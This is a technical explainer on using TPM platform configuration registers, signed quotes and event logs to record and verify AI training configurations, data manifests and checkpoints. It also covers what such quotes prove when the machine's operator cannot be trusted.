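# What a TPM quote over job configurations, data manifests and checkpoints proves about how a model was trained

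## What are a TPM, a register extension and a signed quote?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that runs separately from a computer's main software. It stores short records of what the computer has loaded and signs reports about them, usually to show which firmware and operating system the machine started with. In some schemes for checking how AI developers train their models, training software also puts fingerprints of its job configuration, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) into the TPM. The company running the machine then publishes the signed report as evidence of how the model was made.

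A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and nothing in that file shows which data, settings or starting model produced it. Suppose a developer makes a *training claim* that a checkpoint came from a particular configuration, data set and starting model. An outsider could in principle repeat the training and compare the results. For a large model, that takes about as much computation as the original run, and the second result often differs anyway, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time and the small rounding differences grow over many steps. A record made during the run would take far less computation to check, provided the record is true.

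The *operator* runs the training machine. The *verifier* receives the TPM's report and has to decide what to believe. We first consider an operator who has full administrative (root) access but uses it honestly and does not tamper with the hardware.

### Digests

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any size and returns an output of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line settings file or a terabyte of text. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, or to construct an input that produces a digest chosen in advance.

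A digest therefore identifies a file without containing it. Anyone who has the file can recompute the digest and compare. But nobody can tell from the digest alone what sort of file it came from, or whether it came from a file at all, since 32 random bytes look the same.

### Registers and the extend operation

The TPM standard comes from an industry body, and its architecture volume, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), describes the TPM as a component whose state is separate from the host computer's. The host can reach that state only through a fixed set of commands. Part of it is a row of *platform configuration registers* (PCRs), each just large enough for one digest. Apart from a reset, software can change a PCR in only one way, which is to *extend* it:

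PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings of bits end to end. The TPM appends the incoming digest to the register's current value, hashes the result and stores the hash in place of the old value.

Take a register that starts at zero and extend it with a digest *a*, then with a digest *b*:

P₁ = H(0 || a)

P₂ = H(P₁ || b) = H(H(0 || a) || b)

If *b* were recorded before *a*, the register would end at H(H(0 || b) || a), a different value because the outer hash has a different input. To remove *b* from the register's history, someone would have to find a value *x* for which H(P₂ || x) = P₁. A sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct an input that produces a digest fixed in advance, so further extensions only lengthen the history.

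A tutorial from tpm2-software, an open-source project that publishes command-line tools for TPMs, hashes the text "CRITICAL-DATA" and extends the digest into registers 0, 1 and 2, which all start at zero. All three then hold the same value because they have the same history. The tutorial also computes that value with an ordinary hashing program and no TPM. A verifier can therefore check a register by calculating the value that a given sequence of extensions must produce. An operator can do the same calculation, so register values are not secret.

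The exception to the one-way rule is a full reset of the TPM, as at power-on, which returns every register to its starting value, all zeros for most registers. A few registers can also be reset while the machine is running. A single command sets register 16, intended for debugging, back to zero, as tpm2-software notes, so software could erase a record kept there and start a new one without a reboot. A verifier therefore has to know which register holds a record before drawing conclusions from that register's value.

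The calling program usually computes the digest itself and passes it to the TPM with the standard extend command. Another command accepts up to 1,024 bytes of data at a time, and the TPM computes the digest. For longer inputs, a sequence of commands sends the data in pieces. In every case, the calling program chooses what to send. Access control adds little protection by default, because the Trusted Computing Group prescribes an empty password for any register outside a special authorization group.

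### The event log and measured boot

The list of extensions can't be recovered from a register's single digest, so the software that extends the register also keeps an *event log*, an ordinary file with an entry for each extension. Each entry gives the register, the digest that was added and some description of what that digest stands for. On Linux, the start-up log is typically among the kernel's security files, where any program with sufficient privileges can read it.

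The log needs no protection of its own because a verifier can detect tampering by *replaying* it. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend formula to each entry in order, and compares the result with the value the TPM reports. If anyone has deleted, changed or reordered a digest, the two values will differ. A match shows that the TPM received these digests in this order, but not that each digest belongs to the object named beside it. That depends on the program that computed and sent the digest.

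*Measured boot* is the TPM designers' answer to that last problem for one case, start-up. When the power comes on, the processor begins executing code at a fixed location. This code, the core root of trust for measurement, sends the TPM a value that identifies the code. It then hashes the next piece of firmware and extends the digest into a PCR before running that firmware. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, and the boot loader for the operating system's kernel.

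The order of these steps matters because each stage records the next stage's digest before running it. Suppose someone has tampered with the boot loader. Once running, it could send a false digest for the kernel. But the firmware has already extended the register with the boot loader's own digest, and no later program can undo that extension. A verifier who replays the log finds an unfamiliar boot loader and stops trusting everything after it.

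No earlier code measures the first stage, so the verifier has to trust it, usually relying on the platform manufacturer's assurance. Some processors can also start a new chain without a reboot, by protecting a region of memory and measuring the code in it. This is called a *dynamic* root of trust, in contrast to the *static* one that starts at power-on. It still depends on a first measurement that no other measurement checks.

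As the Trusted Computing Group conceives it, measured boot lets a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as the machine reports that state accurately. Someone else judges whether the state is acceptable, so measured boot doesn't prevent bad software from running.

### The three roots of trust

The standard requires three *roots of trust*, which are system elements that one must trust because their misbehavior would go undetected.

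The *root of trust for measurement* produces the measurements and sends them to the TPM. It is typically the main processor running the first start-up code. The *root of trust for storage* is the TPM's shielded memory, which holds the PCR values and the private keys. Outside programs can alter this memory only through the TPM's commands. The *root of trust for reporting* is the TPM's ability to sign a statement about what that memory contains.

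Only the measurement root lies mostly outside the TPM. The standard requires the storage and reporting roots to "supply an accurate digest of all sequences of presented integrity metrics". This covers only what is presented to the TPM, so the measuring code is responsible for making sure a digest is correct before it arrives. The tpm2-software tutorial warns that whoever extends a PCR is inherently trusted. In measured boot, the PCR is extended by code fixed by the manufacturer, but with training digests it is extended by a program that the operator installed.

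### Endorsement keys and attestation keys

A verifier can trust a signature only as far as it knows who holds the key. Each TPM contains a secret random seed and derives from it an *endorsement key* (EK) that is, for practical purposes, unique to that TPM. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the public half, stating that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.

In the standard arrangement the EK decrypts and doesn't sign. The reason is privacy, because if one permanent key signed every report, the recipients could compare notes and follow a machine from service to service. Reports carry the signature of a separate *attestation key* (AK) instead. Any user of a TPM can create one, and so the existence of an AK proves nothing until somebody ties it to a real TPM. A certificate authority can do that without ever seeing a private key:

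1. The platform sends the authority its EK certificate and the *name* of the new AK, an identifier computed by hashing the key's public description.
2. The authority checks the certificate, makes up a secret, and encrypts it so that only the TPM with that EK can recover it. The encrypted package also includes the AK's name.
3. The TPM decrypts the package and releases the secret only if the AK with exactly that name is loaded in the same TPM.
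4. The platform returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the AK.

This links the AK to a genuine TPM but doesn't establish which computer the TPM is in. For that, the standard provides a separate *platform certificate*, in which a manufacturer vouches that the TPM is physically attached to a particular machine.

If software on the host could have the AK sign any data, it could write a fake report and have the TPM sign it. The standard prevents this with TPM_GENERATED, a fixed value at the start of every statement that the TPM composes about itself. An AK signs only digests that the TPM has computed, and signing a digest of outside data requires a ticket from the TPM. When the TPM hashes outside data, it checks the first few bytes and withholds the ticket if they match TPM_GENERATED. A forged report must begin with that value to look genuine, so the AK won't sign it.

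Version 185 of the TPM standard supports two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM, which endorsement keys can use, and ML-DSA, which attestation keys can use, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). This is relevant to training records that people may consult many years later, because anyone who breaks the older algorithms in the meantime could forge reports that look old.

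### What a quote contains

A *quote* is a signed report of PCR values. The requester chooses which registers to include and supplies some data. The TPM then fills in a fixed structure, hashes it and signs the hash with the AK. The fields appear below with values from a sample quote that tpm2-software prints.

| Field | Contents | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| magic | The TPM_GENERATED marker | ff544347 |
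| type | Kind of statement, here a quote | 8018 |
| qualifiedSigner | Identifier of the signing key and its parent keys | 000bfebe… |
| extraData | Data from the requester, usually a nonce | 12345678 |
| clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power | 2260078 |
| resetCount | Number of full TPM resets | 0 |
| restartCount | Resumes, restarts and dynamic launches since the last full reset | 0 |
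| safe | Whether the clock is certain not to have run back | 1 |
| firmwareVersion | Vendor's number for the TPM's own firmware | 3636160019061720 |
| PCR selection | Hash algorithm and a bitmap of registers | sha256, 010000 (register 0) |
| PCR digest | One digest over the values of the selected registers | 32 bytes with SHA-256 |

The *nonce* in extraData is a random number that the verifier picks for a single use. It shows the verifier that the TPM signed the quote after the nonce was sent, so an operator can't reuse a good quote from last month. The TPM copies whatever it receives into this field without interpreting it. The nonce dates only the signature, and the extensions behind the PCR values may have happened at any time since the registers were last reset.

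The clock does not reliably track calendar time. It counts only while the TPM has power (the sample shows just under 38 minutes), the standard allows its nominal rate to be off by up to 15 percent, and the owner can set it forward but not back.

The reset counters are more useful because they can reveal a reset between two quotes. In an example from the Trusted Computing Group, a machine reports a trusted state, loads untrusted software, carries out a transaction, resets, and reports a trusted state again. Both reports are accurate, and the only sign that something happened between them is that resetCount has gone up by one. A verifier needs both quotes to see this. For many AKs, the TPM adds a constant, different for each key, to the counters and the firmware version, again for privacy. This hides the absolute numbers but leaves changes visible. Quotes signed with keys in the part of the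 TPM reserved for endorsement contain the true numbers.

The last field holds only a hash of the PCR values, as the technical note *TPM2_Quote()* explains, and the operator supplies the values and the event log separately and unsigned. The verifier checks the AK's certificate, the signature, the marker and the nonce. It then hashes the supplied PCR values, compares the result with the signed digest, and replays the log to check that it produces those values. If these checks pass, the verifier can rely on the log's digests as the TPM's input, but it still needs reference digests from another source to identify what they represent.

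A program may extend a register after the TPM signs the quote but before the host reads the register values, which makes the comparison fail even though nobody has cheated. Host software can check the match itself and request a new quote until the quote and the values agree.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

The standard defines how a TPM behaves but doesn't require a particular implementation. A *discrete* TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the main board by a slow bus. The host can't access the chip's memory, but the verifier has to trust the wiring between the main processor and the chip. A *firmware* TPM is code that the main processor runs in a special mode, using memory that ordinary software can't access. It has no exposed bus, but it depends on the processor to keep that mode separate from the one ordinary software runs in. Both types can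 follow the same rules for a given class of machine. The rules for PCs are in the Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*.

A *virtual* TPM (vTPM) is software that acts as a TPM for a virtual machine, the usual form of rented cloud computer. Programs inside the virtual machine send it the same commands they would send a physical TPM and get quotes in the same format. But its registers and keys are data held by another program, often part of the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines). Whoever controls that program could change them, so a verifier can trust a vTPM only as much as it trusts whatever runs it.

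A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), unlike a TPM, is a region of memory or a whole virtual machine that the processor stops the host's software from reading or altering. The processor also signs a report of which code the environment started with, using a key rooted in the hardware.

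## How does training software record a job in TPM registers?

Training software can treat a job much as firmware treats a boot. It hashes everything that goes into the job, extends the digests into a register in a fixed order, and then asks the TPM for a quote. The operator in this section has root access and follows the procedure honestly:

1. Write the job configuration in one fixed form and hash it.
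2. Hash the training data into a manifest. Hash the code, the starting weights and the container image (the packaged software environment in which the job runs).
3. Extend these digests into a register before the first training step.
4. Hash each checkpoint when the job saves it, and extend that digest too.
5. Request a quote over the register, with the verifier's nonce.
6. Publish the quote with its signature, the AK's certificate, the register value and the event log.

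AICert, a tool for certifying how a model was made, runs a version of this procedure inside a locked system image. For firmware, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) prescribes which objects to measure and how to log them. It leaves the operating system's registers to whoever supplies the operating system, so a developer who records training there has to choose the conventions and publish them so that a verifier can recompute the recorded values.

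### What the record can cover

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) divides training claims into six kinds. A developer can record all six during a run and tie them to the digest of the finished model.

| Kind of claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Identifiers of the data sets, their versions or digests, and the rules for sampling from them |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration, and the saved versions of the code they come from |
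| Dependencies and environment | Exact package versions, the container image's digest, versions of critical libraries |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form |
| Compute context | Type of accelerator, driver and toolchain versions, in hashed form |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, digests of the output files |

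Their work is a four-page position paper without experimental results, and the scheme does not use a TPM. The developer signs the claims through Sigstore, a signing service for software, and an automated gate checks them before the model enters a trusted environment. The list still works for a TPM record, but it needs to include the starting weights, which none of its six kinds covers. A claim about fine-tuning is incomplete without them.

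Hashing a setting does little to hide it if the setting has few plausible values. For example, anyone can hash every plausible batch size and see which one matches the recorded hash. To keep such a value secret, a developer can hash it together with a long random string and give that string only to the verifier.

### Configuration digests

Two configuration files can specify the same settings but have different hashes. In JSON, a common text format, the order of the batch size and random seed doesn't affect how a program reads them, but swapping them changes the hash. The software therefore sorts the settings, writes numbers in a single format (such as 0.001 instead of 1e-3), and removes optional spaces before hashing. It should also hash the settings the job runs with, after filling in defaults and applying any command-line changes, because the value of a setting left out of the file may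 depend on the version of the training library.

Systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux machines, already uses a TPM to record labeled data. When a user first logs in after a boot, systemd converts part of that user's account record to canonical single-line JSON. It puts the label "login:" and the user's name in front, hashes the whole string, and extends the digest into a register-like slot in the TPM. The label prevents a digest of one type of object from passing for a digest of another. Training software can use labels such as "config:" and "checkpoint:" in the same way. For a large file, it can hash the file first and then hash the label together with the result.

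### Data manifests

The simplest data manifest is a flat list with one line per file, giving its path, size and digest. The software sorts the lines and hashes the list. A verifier who has the list can search it for the digests of known files, but needs the whole list to check even one file against the manifest's digest. The digests alone take up 32 MB for a million files. The file names may also reveal more about the data than the developer wants to publish.

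A *Merkle tree* allows smaller proofs. The software hashes the file digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, remains. For four files with digests d₁ to d₄, the root is

m = H( H(d₁ || d₂) || H(d₃ || d₄) )

To show that the third file is in the data set, the developer gives the verifier the file along with d₄ and H(d₁ || d₂). The verifier hashes the file to get d₃, computes two more hashes and compares the result with m. A proof for one of a million files needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Files and pairs need different labels too. Otherwise, someone could present the hash of a pair as the digest of a file.

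Showing that a file is absent takes more work. If the tree lists the digests in sorted order, the developer can reveal two neighboring entries and show that the missing digest would fall between them. This rules out only an exact copy, since a file with one extra space has a different digest.

The configuration should record how the job used the files, because neither a list nor a tree does. Training usually draws on several sources in set proportions and shuffles the examples, so the configuration should include the proportions and the shuffling seed. It should also include the tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model. If the developer filters the data first, the manifest should list the filtered files that the training program reads, and a separate manifest can list the originals.

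### A worked example

Take a job with three checkpoints and a register that starts at zero. Let *c* be the digest of the configuration, which itself lists the digests of the code, the container image and the starting weights. Let *m* be the manifest's digest, and let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the digests of the checkpoints. The software extends the register twice before training and once after each checkpoint:

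P₁ = H(0 || c)

P₂ = H(P₁ || m)

P₃ = H(P₂ || k₁)

P₄ = H(P₃ || k₂)

P₅ = H(P₄ || k₃)

Written out in full, the final value is

P₅ = H(H(H(H(H(0 || c) || m) || k₁) || k₂) || k₃)

After each extension, the software adds an entry to the event log. The verifier then sends a nonce *n*, and the TPM returns a quote with *n* in its extraData field. The quote's PCR digest is H(P₅) because the request selects only this register.

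The verifier can check the record as follows:

1. Check the AK's certificate, the signature and the TPM_GENERATED marker, and confirm that extraData contains *n*.
2. Start from zero, apply the extend formula to the five digests in the log, hash the result and compare it with the quote's PCR digest.
3. Put the published configuration into canonical form, hash it and compare with *c*. Do the same for the manifest and *m*, and for the released model and k₃.

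If the log leaves out k₂, the replay ends at H(H(H(H(0 || c) || m) || k₁) || k₃), which differs from P₅, so the comparison in step 2 fails. A verifier without access to the training data can still do most of step 3, but has to accept the file digests in the manifest without checking them. How much a match proves about the training depends on whether the verifier trusts the software that sent the digests.

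The software extends *c* and *m* before training so that the register commits the developer to the inputs before there are any results. If the verifier receives a quote over P₂ before training starts, the developer can't later substitute another configuration without contradicting that quote.

Quotes during the run also help preserve the record if the machine loses power. A power loss after the second checkpoint, for example, resets the register to zero, and no later quote can cover what it contained. A quote after every checkpoint limits the loss to one checkpoint interval. When the job restarts, the software extends *c* and *m* again, followed by the digest of the checkpoint from which it resumes. The verifier can then join the two parts of the record at that checkpoint.

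Regular quotes also show roughly when each extension happened. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce on Monday and receives a quote over P₃, then receives a quote over P₄ on Tuesday. The extension with k₂ must have happened after the verifier sent Monday's nonce and before Tuesday's quote arrived.

An untampered record can fail the replay if two processes extend the same register at nearly the same time and then write their log entries in the opposite order. The Trusted Computing Group requires firmware to extend and log as an indivisible action. Training software can do the same by having one process handle both steps for the whole machine.

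### How long the hashing takes

The TPM receives only digests, so nearly all the work is hashing on the host. The estimates here are arithmetic with assumed speeds, not measurements. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a checkpoint that stores 14 bytes for each one. That could be 2 bytes for the weight used in computation, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimizer, a common training algorithm, keeps. The checkpoint's size is

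70 × 10⁹ × 14 bytes = 980 GB

Hashing a 980 GB checkpoint takes 490 seconds at 2 GB per second on one processor stream. SHA-256 has to process its input in order, so more streams can't speed up a single hash. The software can instead cut the checkpoint into pieces, hash them in parallel and then hash the list of results. With 64 streams this takes about 8 seconds, provided the memory or storage can supply 128 GB per second. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour and waits for the hash, each hour of training takes about eight minutes longer with one stream, or eight seconds longer with 64. The developer has to publish the size and order of the pieces, because the final digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file.

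The software hashes the training data only once. A data set of 15 trillion tokens, stored at 4 bytes each, is 60 TB. Hashing it takes a little over eight hours on one stream and about eight minutes on 64.

Hashing inside the TPM is practical only for small inputs. At 1,024 bytes per command, a 980 GB checkpoint would take about 957 million commands.

Developers usually release the weights without the optimizer's data, and the verifier can't hash a full checkpoint without both. The software can instead hash the two parts separately and compute the checkpoint digest from the two hashes. The verifier then hashes the released weights and combines the result with the published digest of the optimizer's data to get the checkpoint digest. Changing the file format or rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the digest, so the record needs an entry for any conversion between the last checkpoint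 and the release.

### Which register to use

A PC's TPM has at least 24 PCRs, and the choice of PCR determines who can erase the record. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (version 1.07, draft, 2025) sets the rules. They depend on *locality*, a number from 0 to 4 that indicates which component sent a command. The hardware enforces locality through the memory address at which the command reaches the TPM. Firmware, the operating system and applications normally use locality 0, and more privileged components use the higher numbers.

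| PCRs | Purpose | How the register can be reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Firmware | Only with the whole machine |
| 8–15 | Operating system | Only with the whole machine |
| 16 | Debugging | By a command from localities 0 to 3 |
| 17–19 | Dynamic root of trust | By a dynamic launch |
| 20–22 | Dynamic root of trust and the system it starts | By a dynamic launch, or by a command from localities 2 and 3 |
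| 23 | Applications | By a command from localities 0 to 3 |

A reset of the whole machine also resets registers 16 to 23.

Ordinary training software can keep its record in registers 8 to 15. The firmware specification forbids operating systems to use 0 to 7, and the TPM refuses to extend 17 to 22 from locality 0, the level at which such software sends commands. Registers 16 and 23 are unsuitable because any program that can send the TPM commands at locality 0 can set them to zero and extend a different history. A verifier could not detect this from the quote's resetCount field, which counts resets of the whole TPM.

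On Linux, other software already uses these eight registers. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* is an informal list of common uses. The boot loader GRUB extends register 8 with its commands and the kernel's command line, and register 9 with the files it reads. The kernel's file-measuring system uses register 10. A start-up program from systemd uses registers 11 to 13 for the kernel image, its settings and its extensions. Shim, a small loader that starts before GRUB on many machines, uses register 14 for certificates and hashes that the machine's owner has added.

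No boot loader uses register 15. Once the operating system is running, systemd's services extend it with a value derived from the disk-encryption key, the machine's identifier and details of its file systems.

The TPM lets several programs share a register, but the verifier then needs all their log entries in the order of the extensions, and separate logs don't show how their entries interleave. Some machines unlock their disks only when certain registers have expected values. A checkpoint digest is unpredictable, so extending it into one of those registers could keep the disk locked. The UAPI Group recommends that such registers contain only data known in advance, and warns against taking over registers that other software uses.

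Whether a register is free depends on how the machine starts. By default, systemd makes its later measurements only if its own start-up program launched the kernel. A server that boots through GRUB without that program may therefore leave register 15 at zero, and training software could use it. The software should read the register before the job begins and log the value. If the value isn't zero, the verifier also needs the earlier log entries that produced it. A second job continues from the value the first job left unless the operator restarts the machine in between.

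TPMs may also hold several *banks* of PCRs, one for each hash algorithm. The draft profile requires support for SHA-256 and SHA-384. If the software extends register 15 only in the SHA-256 bank, register 15 in the SHA-384 bank does not record the job. The software should extend every active bank, as firmware must.

### Alternatives to a PCR

*Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd* (Poettering, 2024) describes another way around the shortage of registers. A TPM has *non-volatile indexes*, small slots of memory that software can allocate. One type of index holds a digest-sized value that software can change only by extending it, like a PCR. The developer could give a training job its own index so that it doesn't have to share a register. But the quote command covers only PCRs, so the software needs a separate command, TPM2_NV_Certify, to have the TPM sign an index's contents.

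Indexes have a weakness that PCRs don't. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete an index and create it again, which has the same effect as a reset. The countermeasure in systemd works in two parts:

- During start-up, systemd extends register 9 with the index's *name*, a digest of its public attributes. If someone later replaces the index with one that has different rules, the names won't match.
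- The rules allow the first write only in an early phase of start-up, which the TPM recognizes from the value of register 11. If someone recreates the index with the same rules later on, nobody can start a new history in it before the next boot.

A training record in an index therefore needs support from the boot process, and the quote must also cover registers 9 and 11. Repeated writes wear out the TPM's persistent memory, and a job that saves a checkpoint every hour for three months extends its index more than 2,000 times. For indexes with frequent writes, systemd uses the TPM's working memory instead, although physical TPMs have less of it.

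The quote's extraData field could also contain the digest. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose this for *inference certificates*, which are meant to show which model produced a response. For each response, the software assembles a record containing the time and the hashes of the query, the response and the model's weight manifest. The record also identifies the device, the software version and the precision of the weights. The software passes the record to the TPM as the caller's data for a quote, then stores the signed result in a chain where each certificate links to the previous one.

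To check such a certificate, an auditor would verify the endorsement key's certificate chain and the signature on the quote, then compare the register values with a known system image, the weight manifest's hash with the one the model's developer published, and the response text's hash with the one in the certificate. This is a proposal by two independent researchers, and patent applications are pending on several components of the wider design. The software would have to pass a hash of the record, because the quote field has room for little more than one digest. A verifier who wants a fresh quote also needs a nonce, which has to go into the same field, for instance by being hashed together with the record.

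The method suits a single event such as a response and uses up no registers, but it is less suitable for a history. The TPM signs the caller's data without keeping it, so only the host's files preserve the order of the certificates. Software could continue the same chain in two different ways, and the TPM would sign both. With a PCR between 8 and 15, a second version of the history would require restarting the machine, which would raise resetCount.

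### Joining records from many machines

Large training jobs run on many machines, each with its own TPM and its own part, or *shard*, of the checkpoint. In the simplest arrangement, every machine hashes its shard and sends the digest to a coordinator, which lists the digests in order, hashes the list and extends the result into its own TPM. If 128 machines share the 980 GB checkpoint equally, each hashes about 7.7 GB, which takes about four seconds on one stream at the assumed speed. The verifier then checks only one quote. But the other machines' TPMs record nothing about the job, and the coordinator can't recompute the digests it received over the network.

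A fuller record uses every TPM. One way to build it, for N machines, is the following:

1. The coordinator draws up a roster with each machine's AK, its position in the job and a random identifier for the run. Every machine extends the roster's digest *r*, then *c* and *m*.
2. At a checkpoint, machine *i* hashes its shard, extends the shard digest sᵢ and sends it to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator computes k = H(s₁ || s₂ || … || s_N) in the order of the roster and sends k back. Every machine extends it.
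4. The verifier sends a nonce, and every machine returns a quote and its log.

After the first checkpoint, the register on machine *i* should have the value

H(H(H(H(H(0 || r) || c) || m) || sᵢ) || k)

The verifier replays all N logs and checks that *r*, *c*, *m* and *k* are the same in each. It then recomputes *k* from the shard digests in the logs. If a machine's record is missing, the verifier can identify the machine from the roster. For thousands of machines, the coordinator can arrange the shard digests in a Merkle tree, so the verifier can check the shards of randomly chosen machines without collecting every log.

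When a machine fails during a long run and the operator replaces it, the coordinator issues a new roster. Every machine then extends the digests of the roster and of the checkpoint from which the job resumes into its TPM. If the job resumes on 96 machines rather than 128, the same weights are split into different shards, and all the shard digests change. The software can avoid this by dividing each weight matrix into fixed-size blocks and hashing them in a fixed order, regardless of which machine holds them. The checkpoint's digest then depends only on its contents, and a verifier with the released weights can recompute the part that covers the weights on a single machine.

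## What does a valid quote establish if nothing on the host is trusted?

Assume the TPM is genuine and nobody has tampered with it or its wiring, but the verifier trusts no software on the training machine. The operator has root access and may have altered any program there, including the *measuring software*, which computes the digests of the training files and sends them to the TPM. The operator also supplies the event log and the published files. The verifier can rely only on the TPM's signature, the properties of the hash function, and its own record of what it sent and received.

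### Requesting the quote

*A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (RFC 9684; Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2024) standardizes the exchange for routers and other network equipment. The verifier sends a nonce, a list of registers with a hash algorithm, and the name of the certificate for the key that should sign. The device returns the quote and its signature, along with register values that the standard explicitly marks as unsigned. The verifier requests the event log separately and can ask for only the entries after the last one it has.

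The standard requires the nonce's randomness to come from outside the device. An operator who could predict the nonce could prepare the quote in advance. The standard defines log formats for firmware, Linux file measurements and the start-up of network equipment, so a training record would need its own format.

### The checks in order

The verifier first checks that an authority it trusts issued the AK's certificate, because an operator that ran the authority could certify a key kept in ordinary software. The verifier also checks that the TPM generated the key, that the key can't leave the TPM, and that it is *restricted*, the standard's term for a key that won't sign forged TPM reports. These checks are needed because the quote command accepts any signing key. The operator can't misstate these properties, because the key's name is a hash of the public description that contains them.

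The verifier next checks the signature, the TPM_GENERATED marker and the nonce. The signature isn't enough without the marker, because an AK can also sign data from outside the TPM, provided that data doesn't begin with the marker. The verifier also checks that the type field identifies the statement as a quote, because the AK signs other kinds of TPM statement.

The verifier then compares the quote's PCR selection with its request. If the request includes a register that doesn't exist in the chosen bank, the TPM leaves it out without reporting an error, so a valid quote may cover less than the verifier asked for. The examples below use register 15 in the SHA-256 bank. Unlike registers 16 and 23, register 15 can't be reset by a command.

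The verifier can now replay the log and compare the result with the quoted register value. A match identifies the list of digests uniquely. Take the job with a configuration digest *c*, a manifest digest *m* and three checkpoint digests k₁, k₂ and k₃, whose register ends at P₅, and suppose a different list also led to P₅. The TPM computes P₅ by hashing the previous register value joined to the last digest. So either two different inputs have the same hash, or both lists end with the same digest and had the same register value before it. Repeating this argument one step back at a time leads either to two inputs with the same hash or to the start of one list. In the second case the other list is longer, and one of its hashes must equal the starting value, which is 32 zero bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make SHA-256 do either.

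A replay covers only the time since the register last returned to zero. The verifier compares both counters to learn whether the register returned to zero between two quotes.

| Event | Register 15 | resetCount | restartCount |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM Reset, as in an ordinary reboot | Returns to zero | Rises by one | Returns to zero |
| TPM Restart, as after hibernation | Returns to zero | Unchanged | Rises by one |
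| TPM Resume, as after sleep | Keeps its value | Unchanged | Rises by one |
| Dynamic launch | Keeps its value | Unchanged | Rises by one |
| Clearing the TPM for a new owner | Keeps its value | Returns to zero | Returns to zero |

A verifier that looked only at resetCount would miss a TPM Restart, which also erases the record.

Clearing the TPM is a possible loophole, because the operator could then reboot until resetCount returned to its old value. But the Trusted Computing Group's rules require clearing to destroy ordinary AKs, so the operator couldn't sign the next quote with the same key. The exception is an AK that the TPM derives directly from its endorsement seed, because the operator can derive the same key after clearing. The verifier should therefore insist on an AK that can't be recreated after clearing.

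Finally, the verifier hashes the published configuration, manifest and model and compares the results with *c*, *m* and k₃. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) calls the values a verifier expects *reference values*. The firmware's manufacturer can supply them for measured boot, but the developer usually supplies both the digests and the files for a training record, so a match shows that the developer's statements are consistent with each other. The comparison is stronger evidence when the verifier has its own copy of a file, such as a public data set.

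### What follows if every check passes

A valid quote shows that the TPM holding this AK signed it after the verifier sent its nonce, and that register 15 contained P₅ at that moment. It also shows that the TPM had received exactly *c*, *m*, k₁, k₂ and k₃ for that register, in that order, since the register was last at zero. Both conclusions assume that the authority checked the key properly and that nobody has found a way to produce SHA-256 collisions.

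This matches the standard's guarantee about "all sequences of presented integrity metrics". The words "all sequences" let the verifier treat the list as complete and in order. The word "presented" limits the guarantee to what reaches the TPM, which is a register number and 32 bytes. The extend command has no field for a file name, and the quote doesn't identify the program that sent the digest. Even if the software sends a whole file for the TPM to hash, the register ends at the same value as if the software had sent only the digest, so the verifier can't tell which happened.

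Five extend commands are enough to create this record, whether the machine trained for three months or not at all, so an operator with root access can get a valid quote for a false training claim.

### The quote as a commitment

The quote still limits what the operator can claim later. Suppose the verifier has a quote over P₂, the register value after *c* and *m*. If the operator then publishes a configuration with a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001, the file's hash won't match *c*. If the operator also changes the log to fit the new file, the log won't replay to P₂. The same applies to a checkpoint once the verifier has a quote that covers its digest.

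The operator has more freedom with digests that the TPM has received but not yet included in a quote. Suppose it extends k₂ and then decides not to disclose that checkpoint. It can reboot the machine, extend *c*, *m* and k₁ again, and continue with the digest of a different checkpoint. The new log replays correctly and agrees with every earlier quote, and only the counters show the reboot. A power failure changes them in the same way, so they don't show why the machine rebooted. A long run may well include some legitimate restarts, so the verifier can't treat each one as fraud, but it can request quotes often enough that the operator could drop few digests between them.

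An operator with several machines could also record a different history in each TPM and show the verifier only the most convenient one. The verifier can prevent this by agreeing with the operator on one AK and one register before training begins.

### Dating the commitments

Suppose the verifier requests a quote on three days in June, each time with a new nonce, and receives each quote within a minute. The AK and both counters stay the same throughout.

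| Quote received | Register value | New digests in the log | When the TPM received them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | P₂ | *c*, *m* | By 1 June |
| 15 June | P₄ | k₁, k₂ | Between 1 and 15 June |
| 29 June | P₅ | k₃ | Between 15 and 29 June |

A digest that first appears in a quote was added to the register before that quote and after the previous one. There is no earlier quote to set an earliest date for *c* and *m*, which may have been in the register since the last reboot.

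If the verifier had requested only the quote of 29 June, it would have the same log and final value, but it would know only that the TPM had received all five digests by then. The operator could have sent them all that morning, after choosing a configuration and a manifest to suit a model it had already finished. The log would still list the configuration first, because the register preserves the order in which the digests arrived, not the order in which the files were made.

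The TPM's clock helps a little. According to the Trusted Computing Group, it correctly orders events more than a millisecond apart, except around resets and similar interruptions. If the operator requested extra quotes during the run with its own nonces, the verifier can use their clock values to place them between the quotes the verifier requested.

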